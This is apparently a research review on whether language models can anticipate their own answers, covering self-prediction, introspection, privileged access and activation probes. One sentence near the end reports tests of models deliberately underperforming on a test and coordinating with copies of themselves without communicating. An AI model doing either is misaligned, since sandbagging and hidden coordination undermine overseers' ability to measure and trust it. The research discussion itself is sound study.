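Entropy can also rise because a model only partly avoids its answer. If the model in the first example halves the weight it gives to A instead of removing it, the probabilities become about 0.43, 0.43, 0.10 and 0.04. The entropy rises from 0.96 to 1.09 nats, although removing A would have lowered it. Partial avoidance is plausible, since even the best models changed only about half of the answers they should have. Higher entropy therefore doesn't rule out anticipation in Grok 3, Qwen 3 or the Gemini models.

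Lower entropy is also weaker evidence against noise than it seems. The simplest form of noise would even out the probabilities, as a higher temperature does. At temperature 2, the probabilities in the first example become roughly 0.44, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.10. The entropy is higher, but A is still the most probable option. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman recorded the most probable option as the answer, so this kind of noise would not have changed any recorded answer.

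Noise can raise the change rate only if it alters the ranking of the options, and that doesn't have to increase entropy. For example, swapping the probabilities of A and B changes the answer but not the entropy. Noise would also tend to promote the runner-up, since its probability is closest to the top option's. A model could therefore pass both the second-choice test and the entropy test if the word "incorrect" merely added more noise than the neutral message did.

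That would still not explain the fall in GPT-4.1's entropy. Entropy would fall if the model ruled out an uncertain first choice, but also if something in the game's format made the model more decisive in general. Comparing the game with the neutral version would be more informative than comparing it with the baseline, because the neutral version has the same format as the game.

### Avoiding the obvious answer

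A model could also pass with a strategy that is not among Ackerman's three. If it is told that somebody's answer was wrong, it could assume that whoever answered had picked the most obvious option, rule that option out, and choose the next most plausible one. This strategy requires no information about the model itself.

This strategy would probably pass all of Ackerman's tests. The next most plausible option is often right when the obvious one is wrong, and it will usually be the model's own second choice. Entropy can change as it does when a model anticipates its answer, because in most cases the model is ruling out the same option.

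The strategy can also be rational, leading a model to change its uncertain answers and keep its confident ones. Suppose the model believes there is a 90% chance that the earlier answer was the most obvious option, and that the other three options share the remaining 10% equally. When told that the earlier answer was wrong, it should multiply each option's probability of being right by the chance that the earlier answer was something else. In the example with 0.60 and 0.30, A's weight becomes 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's becomes 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.29, so the model switches to B. In the example with 0.95 and 0.03, A's weight is 0.095 and B's is 0.029, so the model stays with A.

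This strategy is hard to distinguish from output anticipation because the option a model finds most obvious is usually the one it would choose. The two lead to different choices when a model's baseline answer is unusual. If most models would answer B but this one would answer A, it should avoid A if it anticipates its own answer, and B if it guesses what people or models in general would say. An experimenter could also attribute the unseen wrong answer to another model and see whether the change rate stays the same.

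Even these comparisons may not settle every case. A model might find the most obvious option through the same steps that would lead it to its own answer. It would then have information about its output and use it to change what it says, but it would treat that information as a fact about the question rather than about itself.

### Why uncertain answers change more

If a model avoids its baseline answer by anticipating it, it should do so most easily when it is nearly certain what it would say. But in every model Ackerman could check, a changed answer was more likely when baseline entropy was higher, meaning the model was less certain. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* had earlier reported the reverse for a smaller group of models, including GPT-4.1. The later, broader analysis is the better guide on this point too.

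Ackerman expects a person who can imagine their own answer to fail to change it only when they are unsure what they would have said. Even then, they would be guessing among four options and would change their answer 75 percent of the time. He concludes that if the models simulate their own behavior, they do it differently from humans. He speculates that this is because they have no equivalent of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals use both to recall facts and to simulate what they will do. He has not yet tested people on the game, so his expectations of them are based on intuition.

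A simpler explanation is that uncertain answers are unstable to begin with. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, which also hid models' answers from them. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. In a second prompt, they showed it the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". They also gave it advice from a fictional model, to which they could assign any accuracy. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or had its own answer replaced by "xx".

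When Kumaran and colleagues hid both the first answer and the advice, Gemma had no new information but still changed some of its answers. It did so more often when it had been less confident, and the relationship was nearly linear. GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its answers in this condition.

Some of these changes come from random sampling, because Kumaran and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1. If a model gives one of two answers 80 percent of the time, two independent attempts will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of cases. If it gives that answer 95 percent of the time, they will differ in 9.5 percent. Ackerman avoids most of this variation by recording the most probable option, but a small change in wording can still change which option that is when the two are close in probability.

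The link between entropy and change in the Second Chance Game may therefore come partly from answers that would have changed anyway. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers after the neutral message and 50 percent in the game, ordinary instability could account for up to two fifths of the changes in the game, and these would mostly be on uncertain questions. A better measure would be how much more often answers change in the game than after the neutral message at each level of entropy.

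Weak avoidance would have the same effect. A model may anticipate its answer correctly but lower that answer's probability only a little. Halving the weight on A creates a tie when the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, but A remains the most likely answer when they are 0.95 and 0.03. The entropy relation would then reflect the model's limited ability to change its output and would not be evidence against anticipation.

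The model may also not believe the message, which was often false because models also received it for questions they had answered correctly. A model that knows it would answer A, and is almost sure that A is right, may have good reason to repeat A if it is trying to be correct. It would then be disobeying the instruction even though it knows its answer. Separate change rates for questions the model got right and wrong at baseline would show how often it repeated a correct answer, but they would not fully settle this, since a model can also be confident and wrong.

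The latitude experiment gives some idea of how confidence protects an answer against conflicting advice. When the advice conflicted with its hidden first answer, Gemma changed its answer less than half the time only if its initial confidence was above a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues put that threshold at 0.77 when they described the adviser as 50 percent accurate, 0.92 at 60 percent and 0.96 at 70 percent. An ideal reasoner would keep its answer whenever its confidence was higher than the adviser's accuracy, so Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement. Above these thresholds, though, it quickly became less likely to change its answer. Gemma could behave this way without anticipating anything, because the advice named the other option.

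### When the model can see the answer

Showing a model its earlier answer removes the need to anticipate it. If the model still repeats the answer when it should change it, the cause is something other than a failure to anticipate.

Models are much more likely to keep their first answer when they can see it. When the first answer was visible and the adviser's was not, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer, and GPT-4o did so only 0.7 percent of the time. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 13.1 percent of visible answers and 32.5 percent of hidden ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2 percent of visible answers and 85.0 percent of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people who become more convinced of a choice after making it.

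The researchers also checked whether the model was just copying what it saw. In an easy task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when it saw its real answer, so it was still using the question. The bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared when they told the model that the answer came from another model. It then changed 33.2 percent of visible answers and 31.3 percent of hidden ones. The model had given the visible answer extra weight because the prompt presented it as the model's own.

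The Second Chance Game avoids this bias by hiding the answer, so the low change rates in Ackerman's experiment can't be due to models repeating an answer they can see. But hiding the answer also makes it impossible to tell how well a model would follow the instruction if it were told which answer to avoid.

Even knowing exactly what failed is not enough to stop some models from repeating it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, studied eight small models playing Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. When a move fails in such a setup, the software running the game typically adds the move and an error message to the conversation and asks the model to try again. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to make the failed move before and after it appeared in the conversation.

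The record of a failed move often made models more likely to make that move. Gumaan selected failed moves, mostly by altering a correct move, and measured each one's probability against three alternatives. The record raised the average probability from 0.24 to 0.35. This happened mainly because the move appeared in the conversation, since an uninformative reply, "Move received", had almost the same effect as an error message. One of the eight models, Llama 3.2 1B, instead became less likely to make the failed move.

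The effect of seeing a failed move in the conversation depended on how likely the model had been to make that move. When the probability had been below 1 percent, the models never chose the move at temperature 0 before the failure, but chose it 22 percent of the time afterward. When the probability had been above 30 percent, the models chose the move less often after seeing it fail, with the rate falling from 91 percent to 38 percent. This second case is more realistic, since a model usually fails with a move it was likely to make, but the models still repeated many of the failed moves. In a smaller test with three of the models, Gumaan added an instruction not to repeat failed moves, which had no measurable effect.

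Gumaan also described the failure without naming the move, for example by saying that the first attempt had failed because the chosen column was full. This resembles the Second Chance Game, since the model learns that it failed but can't see what it did. For moves with a prior probability above 30 percent, the models chose the same move 60 percent of the time after this description, compared with 91 percent before the failure and 38 percent when they could see the move. They therefore avoided some moves that the conversation did not name. However, the description included the reason for the failure, so a model could have looked for full columns on the board instead of anticipating its own move.

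The models in these games have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Leading commercial models are far larger and may be much better at avoiding a visible mistake. Still, the results show that a model can repeat a failed answer even when it can see that answer. A low score in the Second Chance Game could therefore come from poor control over what the model says, even if the model anticipates its answer well. Running the game with the baseline answer visible would show how much of each model's shortfall comes from poor control, although the choice-supportive bias would make that version harder in a different way.

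## Can models say in advance what they would answer, and is that self-knowledge?

Language models usually predict their own answers poorly unless trained to do it. After such training, some can predict simple features of a short answer about half the time, more accurately than other models that received the same training. Researchers disagree about whether this is self-knowledge or just a by-product of how models answer questions.

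### How the hypothetical-question method works

In the Second Chance Game, a model that anticipates its answer can still fail because it can't change what it says. The hypothetical-question method avoids this problem by testing output anticipation without requiring output modulation. A researcher gives the model a prompt and records its answer, then starts a new conversation, quotes the prompt and asks what the model would say in response. The prediction is correct if it matches the recorded answer.

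The method suits language models better than people. A person who has predicted an answer may remember the prediction and answer to match it, but a model asked in a separate conversation has no memory of what it predicted.

The simplest version of the question, "What would you answer?", is a weak test of self-knowledge because a model can pass it by just answering the quoted prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Name a country in Africa" and the model would answer "Kenya". If it ignores the hypothetical wording and answers the prompt directly, it will say "Kenya" and its prediction will be correct.

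Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, therefore asked models to predict a property of their answer. In one example, they quote the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and ask what the second character of the model's response would be. If the model would say "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". A model that ignores the hypothetical wording will say "Togo" and be wrong. To get "o", it has to settle on Togo without writing it, then use that result to find the second character. A model lacks this kind of access if the information only feeds the answer it ordinarily produces.

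Binder and colleagues also didn't let the models reason in writing before they predicted. Otherwise, a model could have written "Togo" and read off the second letter.

The best tests of self-prediction use prompts that different models answer differently, and ask about a property of the answer that the model can't produce just by starting to answer. Questions with one right answer make poor tests because any capable model can predict what another will say by working out the answer. Asking for the first word of the answer is also a poor test, because a model that ignores the hypothetical wording will produce that word anyway.

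### Early results

Chen, Phang and colleagues used an early form of the method in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023). They gave models the beginning of a text and asked them to pick the next few words from five options. One option was the model's own continuation, three came from other models and one was from the original text, so a random guess would pick the model's own 20 percent of the time. The texts were 400 Wikipedia excerpts and the opening lines of 400 everyday dialogues.

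The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance. The largest, davinci-003, picked its own continuation 26 to 31 percent of the time on Wikipedia and 30 to 37 percent on the dialogues. GPT-4 reached 59.9 percent on the dialogues when the options were six words long.

Chen and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because they accepted only the letter of an option, not an equivalent phrase. But the design could also make models look better than they are. The models could see all the options, so they only had to recognize their continuation, not anticipate it. GPT-4 chose among its own continuation, those of the three smallest GPT-3 models, and the real text, and it may often have picked its own because it was better written than the other models'. One of the four wordings also asked only what the next words would be, without mentioning the model, and the real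 continuation is a reasonable answer to that question.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested whether models could use an answer they had not written down. To give the running time of the best film of 2022, for example, a model has to choose a film without naming it. The researchers gave models nested arithmetic problems, then replaced one step with the model's own result and asked again. Even GPT-4 gave the same final answer less than half the time. In 90 percent of the cases where the final answer changed, the model had solved the replaced step correctly on its own. Questions about a property of an unwritten answer pose the same difficulty, so a model may fail them even if it has settled on an answer.

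In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). The tasks include recognizing text the model wrote, reporting facts about its training and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) says that none of the tasks require a model to simulate itself. However, Binder and colleagues single out one task, Predict Tokens, as similar to their own questions about properties of a model's output. The dataset therefore seems to test output anticipation in at least one task, but an overall score would mix it with factual knowledge, such as which company built the model.

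### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues tested whether training would help. They collected a model's answers to a range of prompts, extracted properties such as the second character of each answer, and trained the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about these properties, paired with the correct replies. The prompts came from six sets, including Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries to continue, and choices between a profitable action and a fairer one. They then tested the model on six other sets, such as lists of animals and choices between short-term and long-term gains. The test questions asked about the same properties, so only the kinds of prompt were new.

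After training, accuracy on the new sets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent for GPT-4o, from 26.4 to 48.5 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and from 16.3 to 37.3 percent for GPT-3.5. Binder and colleagues used a baseline equal to the score a model would get by always giving the most common reply to each type of question. Before training, only GPT-4o scored above this baseline, and only slightly.

The table gives accuracy for several properties, in percent.

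| Property of the answer | GPT-4o before training | GPT-4o after | Llama 3.1 70B before training | Llama 3.1 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5 | 63.2 | 28.4 | 67.3 |
| Third word | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Second character | 19.0 | 49.8 | 19.1 | 47.6 |
| Even or odd number | 40.4 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 63.2 |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3 | 74.4 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| Matches an ethical stance | 78.0 | 86.8 | 60.4 | 72.7 |
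| Among certain options | 77.5 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 89.3 |

After training, both models correctly predicted the second character of their answers almost half the time. This is the clearest evidence that they can anticipate what they would say, because a model can't produce that character by starting its answer, and there are too many possible letters for guessing to work well. They almost never predicted the third word correctly, so whatever they anticipated did not extend far into the answer.

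The last row is the closest to Ackerman's multiple-choice questions. The models had to say yes or no to a question such as whether their answer would be either B or D. Both did well even before training, but there were only two possible responses, and the prompts were exam questions with right answers. A model could therefore succeed by working out the right answer, and another model could predict the first model's answer in the same way.

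Part of the improvement, which was about 17 points for GPT-4o, probably came from models refusing less often rather than predicting their own answers better. Before training, models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes saying that a language model could not predict its own response. Training nearly eliminated these refusals. Binder and colleagues counted refusals as wrong predictions, so the scores before training understate what the models could do.

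### Comparing a model with an outside observer

A model could learn from its training examples that it tends to continue lists of animals with "lion", but an outsider could learn this from the same examples. Binder and colleagues asked whether models also have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an equally informed outside observer lacks. They therefore say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not.

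To test this, they trained a second model on the first model's behavior, with the same number and mix of examples, and compared how well the two models predicted that behavior. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at the task in general. GPT-3.5's advantage over other models in predicting its own behavior was only 0.8 points.

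Binder and colleagues tried to rule out some simpler explanations for the outsider's lower accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples, leveling off at 35.2 percent, which suggests that more examples wouldn't have closed the gap. The training questions might also have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by addressing it as "you" while describing another model. Rewording them to refer to another model raised its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9 to 35.7 percent, still far below the 48.6 percent GPT-4 reached when predicting itself.

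The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model names a cat 60 percent of the time, a bear 30 percent and a bat 10 percent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 percent of the time to be well calibrated. On lists of animals, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 after. GPT-4o's error when predicting Llama was 21.3. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training examples gave only the model's most likely answer, not how likely it was. The improvement was smaller for other properties.

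Binder and colleagues take this as a sign that models simulate the whole range of answers they might give. If so, the models have information that would reveal both their answer and how sure they are of it. But the experiment doesn't show that they can use it to judge their confidence. A model that converted each possible animal into its second letter would get the proportions right without representing how certain it was.

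### Predicting changed behavior

If a model's predictions come from stored facts about its past behavior, they should become outdated when its behavior changes. Binder and colleagues trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of predictions about GPT-4o's new behavior. This training also changed the model's answers to other prompts. They then tested whether it would predict the new answer or the old one on prompts where its answer had changed.

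On average, 35.4 percent of the model's predictions matched its new behavior and 21.7 percent matched its old behavior, so more than 40 percent matched neither. When predicting which ethical stance it would take, the model matched its new behavior 76.0 percent of the time and its old behavior 24.0 percent. That question has only two possible answers, so guessing would match each behavior 50 percent of the time. GPT-4's results were similar, but GPT-3.5's were weaker.

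This makes stored facts about the old behavior an unlikely explanation. If training on Claude's answers made GPT-4o choose the more cautious option more often, its predictions could shift in the same direction without tracking individual answers, which could account for some of the result on ethical questions. Such a general shift is harder to use as an explanation for the first-word result, since the first word has many possible values. The model's first-word predictions matched its new behavior 43.6 percent of the time and its old behavior 22.5 percent. However, the first word is also the property a model can most easily get right by ignoring the hypothetical wording.

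Binder and colleagues suggest that the models work by self-simulation. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model would first arrive internally at "Fuji" and then extract the second letter, "u". Because the first step uses the same process as answering, a change in the model's answers would automatically change its predictions. Self-simulation would also explain why another model predicts those answers less accurately, since the other model would have to reproduce the first one's process from examples. The researchers didn't look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

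### What the trained models could not predict

Most of the models did no better than the baseline when they had to predict properties of longer answers, such as the name of a story's main character, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain this too, because a model can work out a one-word answer in the step in which it makes its prediction, but writing a story takes many steps.

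Binder and colleagues also list predicting whether an answer would be correct among the failures in their early experiments. This is confidence assessment, so some of these models could predict features of their answers but not whether those answers would be right, which is the opposite of the pattern Ackerman proposed. The evidence is thin, however, because Binder and colleagues mention this failure only as one of several, and Kadavath and colleagues had some success in training models to estimate their chances of being right.

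In the first version of their paper, Binder and colleagues (2024) describe a case where a model predicted itself well but no better than another model did. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer in response to hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time, against a baseline of 50 percent, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time. Accurate self-prediction alone is therefore not evidence of privileged access, since outsiders can easily learn some of a model's habits.

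Training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The models got better at Predict Tokens but not consistently at the other tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset.

### Predictions without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models, most of them newer than those in Binder and colleagues' study, without training them to predict themselves. In one test from their Introspect-Bench, a model has to name a particular word, such as the second, of the answer it would give to an open-ended question. Scores ranged from 38.2 percent for Nous Research's Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o scored 55.8 percent, which seems far better than its 7.4 percent on third words before training in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

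The difference may depend on which words the models had to predict. Naphade and colleagues write in the main text that the questions covered the first to the tenth word, but in the appendix, where they give the exact prompt, the range is the first to the third. A score of 60 percent would be impressive if the questions went up to the tenth word, but much less so if a third of them asked for the first word, which a model can get right by starting its answer. In that case, GPT-4o could reach 55.8 percent by getting every first word right and about a third of the others.

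Many stories begin with "The" or "Once upon a", so a model could also guess these words without anticipating its own answer. The prompt uses "The" as its example of a reply. A baseline that always guesses the most common word in each position, like the one Binder and colleagues used, would show how much this matters.

The results table also leaves it unclear whether the scores for the ten models measure how well each model predicted itself. The table has a separate row labeled "Self Introspection", with a score of 54.55 percent on this test, and this isn't the average of the other rows, which is 52.3 percent.

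In another test, Naphade and colleagues asked a model to predict what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning about them. They generated 750 two-option dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most. They asked the model for the probability that it would choose each option, once as an immediate response and once as a prediction of what it would say after reasoning. Then they let it reason and averaged its answers over ten runs. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate responses were. Naphade and colleagues say this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behavior.

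This conclusion is doubtful because it relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Suppose a model's reasoned answer gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. An immediate response of 0.95 and 0.05 also favors A but has a divergence of about 0.56, while an even split, which favors neither option, has a divergence of only about 0.02. Asking a model to predict its later answer could therefore improve its score just by making it less confident.

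A better prediction could also come from thinking harder about the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues found that asking another model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text. They conjecture that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis. If so, the model may have improved its prediction by solving the dilemma better, without using any information about itself.

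Two other tests work backward from an output. In one, the model reads a text it wrote and has to identify which of several similar prompts produced it. Naphade and colleagues describe five candidate prompts in the main text, but the prompt in their appendix lists three. The scores, from 36.3 to 60.7 percent, are well above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five candidates, but most are not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three. In the other test, a model writes clues to a secret word and a new copy of the model has to guess the word. Every model scored above 90 percent, so this test hardly distinguishes between them.

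Naphade and colleagues also had models predict each other. On average, models predicted their own answers better than other models did. The paper reports p = 0.021 but does not name the statistical test. Unlike the outside predictors in Binder and colleagues' study, these other models had not been trained on the target model's behavior. Each model may have named the word it would write itself, whichever model it was predicting, and so matched its own answers more often. The advantage would then show only that models differ in their writing habits. The comparison also averages over the other models, so it doesn't show whether the most similar or most capable one would have done as well as the target model.

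In a further experiment, Naphade and colleagues tried to show that models can learn to predict their own outputs from ordinary training. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrary labels, then asked what its first or second word would be. The model got better at naming the labels, even though it had never been trained on such questions. However, they restricted its output to the 50 possible labels, and a model that had learned to associate each prompt with a label could give the right one whatever the question was.

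### Does similarity explain the advantage?

Privileged access is hard to establish because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. If Llama is better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior, this may be because GPT-4o learned from different data and behaves differently. A fairer test would compare Llama's predictions with those of a model almost identical to Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to control for similarity between models. They used 21 open models, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured each model's preferences directly, by comparing the probabilities it gave to two sentences or two possible next words, and also by asking it questions such as "Which word is a better continuation?" If models have privileged access,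 a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's probabilities.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, and the second used words that might follow a passage. The passages included news articles, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words. The last two have no right answer, so models can differ more on them. In both experiments, a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The same was true when Song and colleagues looked only at the largest models.

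The lack of an additional effect is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. If a model reported its preferences perfectly, its answers would be identical to its own probabilities, so they would match another model's probabilities exactly as well as the two models' probabilities match each other. Similarity between the models would then explain the whole pattern, and a statistical test that controls for it would find no additional effect.

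The low correlations are better evidence against introspection. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, whereas perfect self-reporting would give a correlation of 1. The answers were also not significantly closer to the model's own probabilities than to those of other models in the same family. Most models still did well at identifying the grammatical sentences, so misunderstanding the questions can't fully explain the low correlations.

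Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained models to predict themselves and controlled for similarity only by using the same training examples. They also acknowledge that their own result is null and that larger commercial models might do better.

Binder and colleagues' experiment on changed behavior partly answers this objection. The versions of the model before and after the change were much more alike than Llama and GPT-4o, yet the changed model's predictions still matched its current behavior better than its old behavior. In addition, Song and colleagues asked models which word was better, not which one they would choose, and a model can think one word is better while being more likely to write another. Their results show that models' opinions about language are a poor guide to their probabilities, but they don't show what a model would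 say if asked to predict its own choice.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present more recent evidence for privileged access in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Another model then predicted how the first would judge a patient who differed in one or two features. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the largest possible improvement.

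Models' own explanations were more helpful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. These models had no special training in self-prediction, so one of Song and colleagues' criticisms does not apply, but similarity could still explain the result. A model that tends to treat age as important may mention age when it explains one answer and also rely on age in the next case. Its explanation would then be useful even if the model had no information about how it reached the first answer.

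Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predicting models into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve.

### Is self-simulation introspection?

Even if models do have privileged access, some researchers would not call it introspection. According to Naphade and colleagues, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic restricts the term to explicit reasoning about internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. He has tested for this by altering activations and asking models whether they noticed. Under this definition, a model that accurately predicts its answers is modeling itself but not necessarily introspecting. Naphade and colleagues find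 the definition too narrow and count a model's predictions of its own behavior as a form of introspection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept privileged access as a requirement but argue that it isn't enough. To show why even this requirement needs careful testing, they re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues made one set of labels unrelated to the input's meaning, the models' accuracy dropped nearly to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. The models had probably been learning about the text rather than about themselves.

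Their second requirement is that the model represents its own internal states. When a model continues the list of countries, some internal state must stand for Togo. The model could use this state to work out that the second letter is "o" without representing Togo as the answer it would give. It would treat its prediction as a fact about the list, just as it might when working out the second letter of the capital of France. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude that if self-simulation explains Binder and colleagues' result, it satisfies the first requirement but not the second.

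They compare the second requirement to reflection in computer programming. Any program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Similarly, every task a model does depends on its internal states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody considers that introspection.

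Part of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". Binder and colleagues define it by what a model can report and leave open how the model does so. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticize use such functional definitions, but object that the word suggests more. They add that accuracy alone can't show whether a model meets their second requirement, because a simple mechanism could produce the same reports. Settling the question would take experiments in which the two explanations predict different behavior, and ultimately evidence about how the model works inside.

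Output anticipation requires only usable information about the coming answer, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. A model that simulates its answer and extracts the second letter has that information, whether or not it represents the answer as its own. But the model may be unable to use the information for other purposes. Binder and colleagues also tested their trained models on coordinating with copies of themselves without communicating and on deliberately doing worse on a test, and found no clear improvement on either task.

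## What inside a model could carry each kind of knowledge?

Before a language model writes an answer, the numbers it computes already contain some information about what the answer will be and whether it will be right. There is much less evidence that models can use this information for anything besides writing the answer. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal state and asked the model about it, or trained the model to report on that state.

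### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One simple way to find the weights is to average the activations over questions the model got right, do the same for those it got wrong, and subtract:

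w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

A new question's score measures how far its activations lie from the midpoint between the two averages, in the direction w. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. If a new question has activations (2.5, 4), the first is 0.5 above the midpoint of 2, so the probe predicts a right answer.

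An accurate probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model can access or use it. Researchers train the probe on labels that mark which answers were right, and the model isn't given those labels. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with being right. If a model is good at geography, for example, a probe could do well just by detecting geography questions.

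To find out whether activations affect behavior, researchers have to change them. They usually add a list of numbers to the activations, such as the difference w, and see what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues did this when they made Gemma abstain more often. The added numbers may carry more information than the researcher intended, as in that experiment.

### Signs that an answer will be right

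Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the difference between averages to predict whether six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. They recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They trained the probe on trivia questions, then tested it on other trivia questions and on five different kinds of question.

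They compared the probe with the confidence the model stated when asked, and with a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, without the model's activations. The table gives each method's AUC, averaged over the six models. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
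| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Math word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe, so that result alone would not show that the probe had found anything specific to the model. The probe did much better on most of the other questions, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about a model's own abilities that the question's text does not.

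However, the probe could be detecting how well known something is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the probe gave its highest scores to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whose birth years most models would know. We could check this by training a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's successes. If it did equally well, the signal would be about the question rather than the model.

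The probe was close to chance on word problems, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model. It did well on simple arithmetic, so the difficulty was not just that the problems involved numbers. Word problems take several steps, and whether a model gets one right may depend on steps it has not yet taken. Probes trained on word problems did better, so the activations contained some relevant information, but in a different form from the one found with trivia questions.

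The probe generally predicted the models' success better than their stated confidence did. An exception was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence predicted its success on simple arithmetic better than the probe did, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.84.

Some models also occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. They did so on questions with very low scores, lower than those of most questions they tried to answer and got wrong. This suggests the signal is related to models' behavior. But the researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained the probe, so the probe may have partly learned to detect that the model was about to say those words. If so, some of what looks like confidence is information about the coming output.

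### A signal that leaves out the answer

Some evidence suggests that models have a confidence signal that doesn't contain the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a case study of how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The mechanism for recognizing them seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite Ferrando and colleagues, who found similar signals that affect whether a model refuses to answer.

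As with the tip-of-the-tongue state, familiarity could help a model decide, before it has retrieved the answer, whether to attempt a question. But it is only a rough guide, because a model may recognize a person's name without knowing their birth year. It would also help little with a reasoning question that contains only familiar terms.

### Information about the coming answer

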